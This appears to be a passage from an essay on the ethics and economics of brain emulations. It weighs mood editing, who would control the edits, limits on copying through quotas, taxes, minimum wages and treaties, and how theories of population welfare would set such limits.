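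Another worry is that feelings should fit what is happening. When a friend dies, someone whose grief would have felt like −2 would feel 1 after the edit. She would be sadder than usual but still feel good overall. Many of us would find that disturbing in a friend, and she might find it disturbing too. Still, people's moods already differ a great deal, and nobody thinks the Scottish woman's optimism is fake because it comes from her genes. The objection is more convincing when someone edits a person who already exists. Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to a human psyche could destroy someone's identity, and an emulation has a human psyche. Ruth's agreement to be copied doesn't cover a copy whose temperament she wouldn't recognise.

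In a 2016 comment at Econlib, a reader recalls the lift operator in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who has just enough intelligence to run a lift and is ecstatic whenever he reaches the roof and sees the sky. The reader thinks it extraordinarily cruel to make such a person, and asks why his makers didn't just put buttons in the lift. The example is disturbing partly because they stunted his mind, which editing someone's mood needn't do. But they also fitted his happiness to their own convenience, and an employer who edits its workers' moods would be doing the same.

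### Who would hold the controls?

Pearce asks of his own paradise, "Who are the sysadmins?" He also says that heavenly virtual worlds need no more computing power or energy than hellish ones. He means this as encouragement, but it implies that cruelty would take no more of either than kindness. Anyone who can add 3 to the hourly welfare of each of 10,000 emulations can presumably subtract 3 instead, a total loss of 30,000 an hour.

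Even an employer with no wish to hurt its workers could misuse the controls. It could improve their moods only during working hours, so that every break feels flat by comparison. Workers who might have wanted an evening off would then ask for another shift, and this would be cheaper than paying them a bonus.

Pearce expects people to edit their own genes, moods and motives as they wish. Self-editing would protect emulations from cruel employers, but an emulation might be tempted to turn up its mood and stop working, and it would soon be unable to pay for its hardware. Letting emulations decide wouldn't protect the desperate either. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* expects that some minds in a low-wage world would accept extensive changes if they would otherwise starve, in return for little more than a promise not to leave them in abject pain.

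Editing could also reduce protest, even if it makes workers truly happy. In the Malthusian world, a human owner has an income of 50 and an emulation has 0.5. Moving 0.01 from the human to the emulation raises the emulation's welfare by about 0.02 and lowers the human's by about 0.0002. The edit adds the same amount of welfare at every income, so it changes neither figure, and the case for sharing the rents on the total view is as strong as before. But contented workers are less likely to demand a share, so the humans who own the capital might find it in their interest to pay for the edit.

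### Doesn't selection already do this?

A defender of editing can reply that natural selection has always shaped our moods without our consent. It gave us anxiety and boredom because they helped our ancestors leave descendants, regardless of how they made us feel. The economist Carol Graham describes a theory that people return to a natural level of cheerfulness after almost anything, including poverty and crime. She found Afghans 20% more likely than Cubans to smile on a given day, well before Afghanistan's life ratings fell to their record low. If happiness isn't worthless when it comes from an inherited cheerful temperament, it's hard to see why it would be worthless when somebody chose that temperament.

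A ban on editing wouldn't make an emulation's mood neutral, because lenders will still choose which temperaments to copy. A reader of Overcoming Bias suggests that competition may keep much of what we like about our minds, because those parts are useful. Where they aren't useful, and no one edits mood, it will depend on what is profitable.

But this reply doesn't justify every edit. Shulman and Bostrom consider whether it would be wrong to engineer new minds to support human privileges, and they offer two reasons why it might be less troubling than engineering a child. A programmer has no obvious default, so she has to choose some preferences for the new mind, and she might be able to build it without deeper wishes that conflict with them. Neither reason applies to an emulation. The scanned person provides a default, and the emulation starts with that person's lifetime of wishes, which the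 edit might suppress.

Selection, unlike editing, also leaves the minds of rejected workers unchanged. If Ruth's copies go on strike and their employer can only select, it has to hire another clan, and the strikers can still say what was wrong with the job. An employer that can edit can instead keep the same workers and raise their mood until they no longer want to strike.

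## Limiting copies to keep incomes above subsistence

People could try to keep emulations' incomes from falling to 0.5, rather than change how it feels to live on that income. If the neutral income is 0.5, a world with 2,500 emulations is much better than the Malthusian one on the total view, but that helps only if someone can keep the number at 2,500.

### Quotas, taxes and minimum wages

In the model economy, a government that allowed only 625 emulations would keep the wage at 2.0. But an emulation running at sixteen times human speed does the work of sixteen people. If all 625 ran that fast, they could do as much work as 10,000 ordinary emulations, and pay per subjective hour would fall to 0.5. The quota would therefore have to limit total subjective hours rather than the number of minds. It would also have to cover any artificial minds that could do the same jobs.

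If firms can trade permits, the rent on each permit will rise to 1.5, the gap between the wage and the running cost. A lender who rents a permit for a new copy will recover the rent from the copy's wage, leaving it 0.5, just enough to cover its running cost. The quota would make emulations scarce, but the permit owners would get the benefit. To raise emulations' incomes, each emulation would have to own its permit and be barred from selling it or pledging it to a lender.

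A tax of 1.5 on each running emulation has a similar problem. Copying stops at 625 emulations, but each keeps only 0.5 after tax. The government could pay the revenue back to the emulations, as long as later copies got none of it.

A minimum wage of 2.0 would limit the number of jobs to 625, but not the number of copies competing for them. If emulations took turns in these jobs, the wages could support 2,500 of them. Each would earn 0.5 on average and work a quarter of the time, which would leave plenty of leisure.

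Hanson told io9 that the further a minimum wage rises above the market wage, the more eager business people would be to evade it by secretly copying themselves. He warned that stopping them might take draconian enforcement. If the wage is 2.0 and an emulation costs 0.5 to run, an owner who pays a hidden copy only its running cost keeps 1.5. A limit that succeeds in raising wages therefore makes it more profitable to steal and enslave emulations. Inspectors would need access to every computer large enough to run an emulation, and encryption could hide what a computer was doing.

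### A limit in one country

Suppose two countries each have half the world's capital. One limits copying enough to keep its wage at 2.0, and the other lets its wage fall to 0.5. A unit of capital earns 12.5 in the first country and 50 in the second. If owners can move capital abroad, they will move it until it earns 50 in both countries. The first country's wage will then also be 0.5, even though it still has only about 310 emulations.

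Controls on capital would protect the wage, but the second country would still produce four times as much. Hanson expects the emulation economy to flourish in the few places that adopt it quickly, and thinks those places would soon dominate the world. If two economies started out equal, and one doubled every month while the other doubled every two months, the faster one would be 64 times as large as the slower one after a year. Shulman adds that this kind of advantage could be military as well as economic, so other countries might abandon their limits to avoid falling behind.

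Countries keep many rules that lose them business, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, an example Assadi gives in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. But a country that grows slightly more slowly than its rivals today has decades to change its rules. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%.

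### Clans that hold back their numbers

Suppose ten clans agree to hold their total at 2,500 members, the number a clan would choose if it were the only one. Each clan has 250 members, the wage is 1.0, and each clan has 125 left after running costs. If only one clan breaks the agreement, it does best by growing to about 2,900 members. The wage then falls to 0.70, leaving that clan with about 570 and each of the others with 49. No clan can safely keep to the agreement unless someone can count the others' members.

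Shulman thinks emulations might be unusually good at such agreements. A superorganism, his term for a self-sacrificing group of copies, could test one saved mind thoroughly and then staff a whole police force with copies of it. It could replace each officer with a fresh copy after a short time to keep their loyalties from drifting. It could also limit its own copying without legal enforcement.

Two superorganisms that distrusted each other could send joint inspection teams into both territories. Any member of a team could raise the alarm alone. The teams would send only short, public messages and regularly return to earlier saved states, so they couldn't carry secrets home. Shulman suggests that many superorganisms could combine in this way into a single world authority, partly to escape Malthusian competition.

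The inspectors would also have to trust their equipment. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest about nuclear inspections, in which entrants had to hide a flaw in software that looked legitimate. The winning program could make an object with hardly any nuclear material pass as a weapon. A country could try to hide a similar flaw in the software meant to protect inspectors from tampering.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that successful species and organisations share values closely on small scales, such as within a brain or a firm, but much less on large ones. Copies in different jobs learn different things, which may be hard to merge into one mind, so constantly replacing them with a standard copy would slow innovation. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains more efficiently. He expects organisations to be at most somewhat larger than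 today's.

His point about innovation is convincing for engineers but weaker for inspectors, whose job changes less. Contracts can't replace the inspectors, because a court can't enforce a limit on copying if nobody can find the hidden copies. But Shulman's solution might not make emulations any richer. He expects a superorganism to spend its profits on experiments and other projects, so its members could produce 1.0 each and still live on 0.5. He also describes superorganisms that would accept losing 90% of their members in a nuclear war, because new copies could replace those lost.

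### Choosing the future or competing into it

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over it. A world in which clans of emulations copy themselves until their incomes fall to subsistence could be another example.

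He identifies three things that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong cooperation between separate powers, or a defensive advantage so strong that communities could ignore their competitors. If competition would decide the future without any of them, then

$$P(E) \;\ge\; P(\bar G)\; P(\bar C \mid \bar G)\; P(\bar D \mid \bar G, \bar C)$$

where $E$ is an evolutionary future and $\bar G$, $\bar C$ and $\bar D$ mean no world government, no strong cooperation and no defensive advantage. Someone who gives each safeguard a 60% chance of arising if the earlier ones fail should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 6.4% or more. If each has a 30% chance, the minimum is 34%. The true figure could be higher, since a world government might have no interest in limiting copies.

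A world government could stop countries from undercutting one another, but it would have to last. If it lost control for four months and the number of emulations doubled every month, 625 would become 10,000. The government could also become a tyranny. Assadi quotes Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state might be very stable, because its rulers could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone.

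Cooperation without a government sometimes works. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and enforced the system themselves. But an extra emulation in a data centre is much harder to notice than a boat in the wrong place. Assadi also discusses treaties that require countries to deposit large sums in advance, which they lose if they cheat. But a country that expected to be 64 times as rich as its rivals within a year might be willing to lose its deposit.

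If defense were easier than attack, a community of emulations could limit its own numbers whatever others did, as some islanders kept their way of life until farming peoples could reach them by ship. The community would also have to keep its capital from moving elsewhere. Even then, most emulations might live at subsistence in other communities.

### Routes that need no deliberate limit

When emulations are cheap to build, the mix of workers and machines that produces the most from a given budget gives low wages, even if growth is unlimited. Investors would choose that same mix. Rivalry between countries might discourage copying without any deliberate limit, because a country that spent too much on workers and too little on machines would fall behind. But rivalry wouldn't push countries away from the low-wage mix, since that mix produces the most.

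A religion or artistic movement could persuade emulations to spend their money on spreading its ideas instead of making copies. Clans that ignored it would grow faster, although they might be won over as new ideas kept appearing. Lenders make this a less promising way to limit copies, because they can finance copies of any productive worker who agrees, even one with no interest in descendants.

Wars and other disasters could also keep numbers down. If one destroyed 90% of the 10,000 emulations but left the other capital intact, the wage would rise to about 1.6. If the population then doubled every month, the wage would be back at 0.5 in less than four months. If the disaster also destroyed 90% of the other capital, the wage wouldn't rise.

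### One protector or many?

Even a well-enforced limit on copies doesn't settle who will protect the emulations that exist. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that people are more vulnerable when they depend on a single party for something important and that party is free to withhold it. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child, but who would also give a man called Balthasar a device that can change the child's personality or kill it. Accepting would be fine if people were perfectly just and terrible if they were cruel. Real people are somewhere in between, including the officials who would supervise Balthasar.

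Chomanski therefore distrusts a single protector. Interest groups could capture a licensing system, and he cites studies that found investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing. He would prefer that private agencies compete to protect emulations, and that countries compete to have them as citizens and taxpayers. An emulation that received poor protection could then pay a different agency or country instead.

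His proposal assumes that emulations have money to spend. At a wage of 2.0, each has 1.5 left after running costs, but at 0.5 it has no money left for protection agencies to compete for. If every emulation insisted on protection that cost 0.05, copying would stop at a wage of 0.55, with about 8,300 emulations. But a single clan willing to go without protection could undercut the others by working for less. Lenders might require protection against thieves, since a stolen copy can't repay its loan, but they would have less reason to pay to protect emulations from lenders.

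Emulations of animals can't sign contracts, so Chomanski suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. That could help poor emulations too, as long as the courts were independent of lenders. A reasonable compromise might be one authority that limits total running time and many agencies that compete over how emulations are treated. But that authority would be able to search every computer, which would give it far more power than one would expect from its narrow job.

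### How tight a limit?

A limit of 625 means 9,375 fewer lives than under free copying. If the neutral income is 0.5, those lives would have had zero welfare, so the loss is small on the total view. If the neutral income is 0.3, each would have had welfare of about 0.5 an hour. A limit also restricts what an emulation can do with its own mind, and it favours the clans that got permits first. Those clans could keep replacing tired members with fresh copies, leaving no room for anyone new.

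Suppose the neutral income is 0.5, nobody edits moods, and markets set wages and rents. The main theories then favour very different limits.

| View | Best number of emulations | Wage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total view | 3,800 | 0.81 |
| Critical level of 0.5 | 1,450 | 1.3 |
| Critical level of 1 | 590 | 2.1 |
| Average view | 0 | – |

If the critical level is above about 1.8, it would be best to have no emulations. If the critical levels range from 0 to 1, every limit between 590 and 3,800 is acceptable, and any tighter or looser limit is worse than at least one of these. On the average view, a ban is best, unless a large background population makes the view work more like a critical-level view.

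On a view that counts only people who already exist, the best policy changes over time. Before anyone makes a copy, the best policy is free copying, because that makes the humans richest. But emulations count once they exist, and when there are more than 100 of them, each new copy lowers their welfare by more than it raises the humans', so the best policy is then to stop copying at once.

On the total view, the planner's equal shares would do better than any of these limits, and if the neutral income is 0.3, a limit would hardly be worth enforcing.

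A supporter of the total view who wants a limit must also consider the risk of tyranny. With a neutral income of 0.5, limiting emulations to 3,800 adds about 1,790 units of welfare an hour compared with free copying. Suppose the authority enforcing the limit might instead become a tyranny in which everyone, humans included, has a welfare of −1. If a well-run limit and a tyranny would last equally long, the limit is worth trying as long as the chance of tyranny is below about 29%. If a well-run limit would eventually lapse into free copying, and a tyranny would last ten times as long as the limit, the chance would have to be below about 4%.
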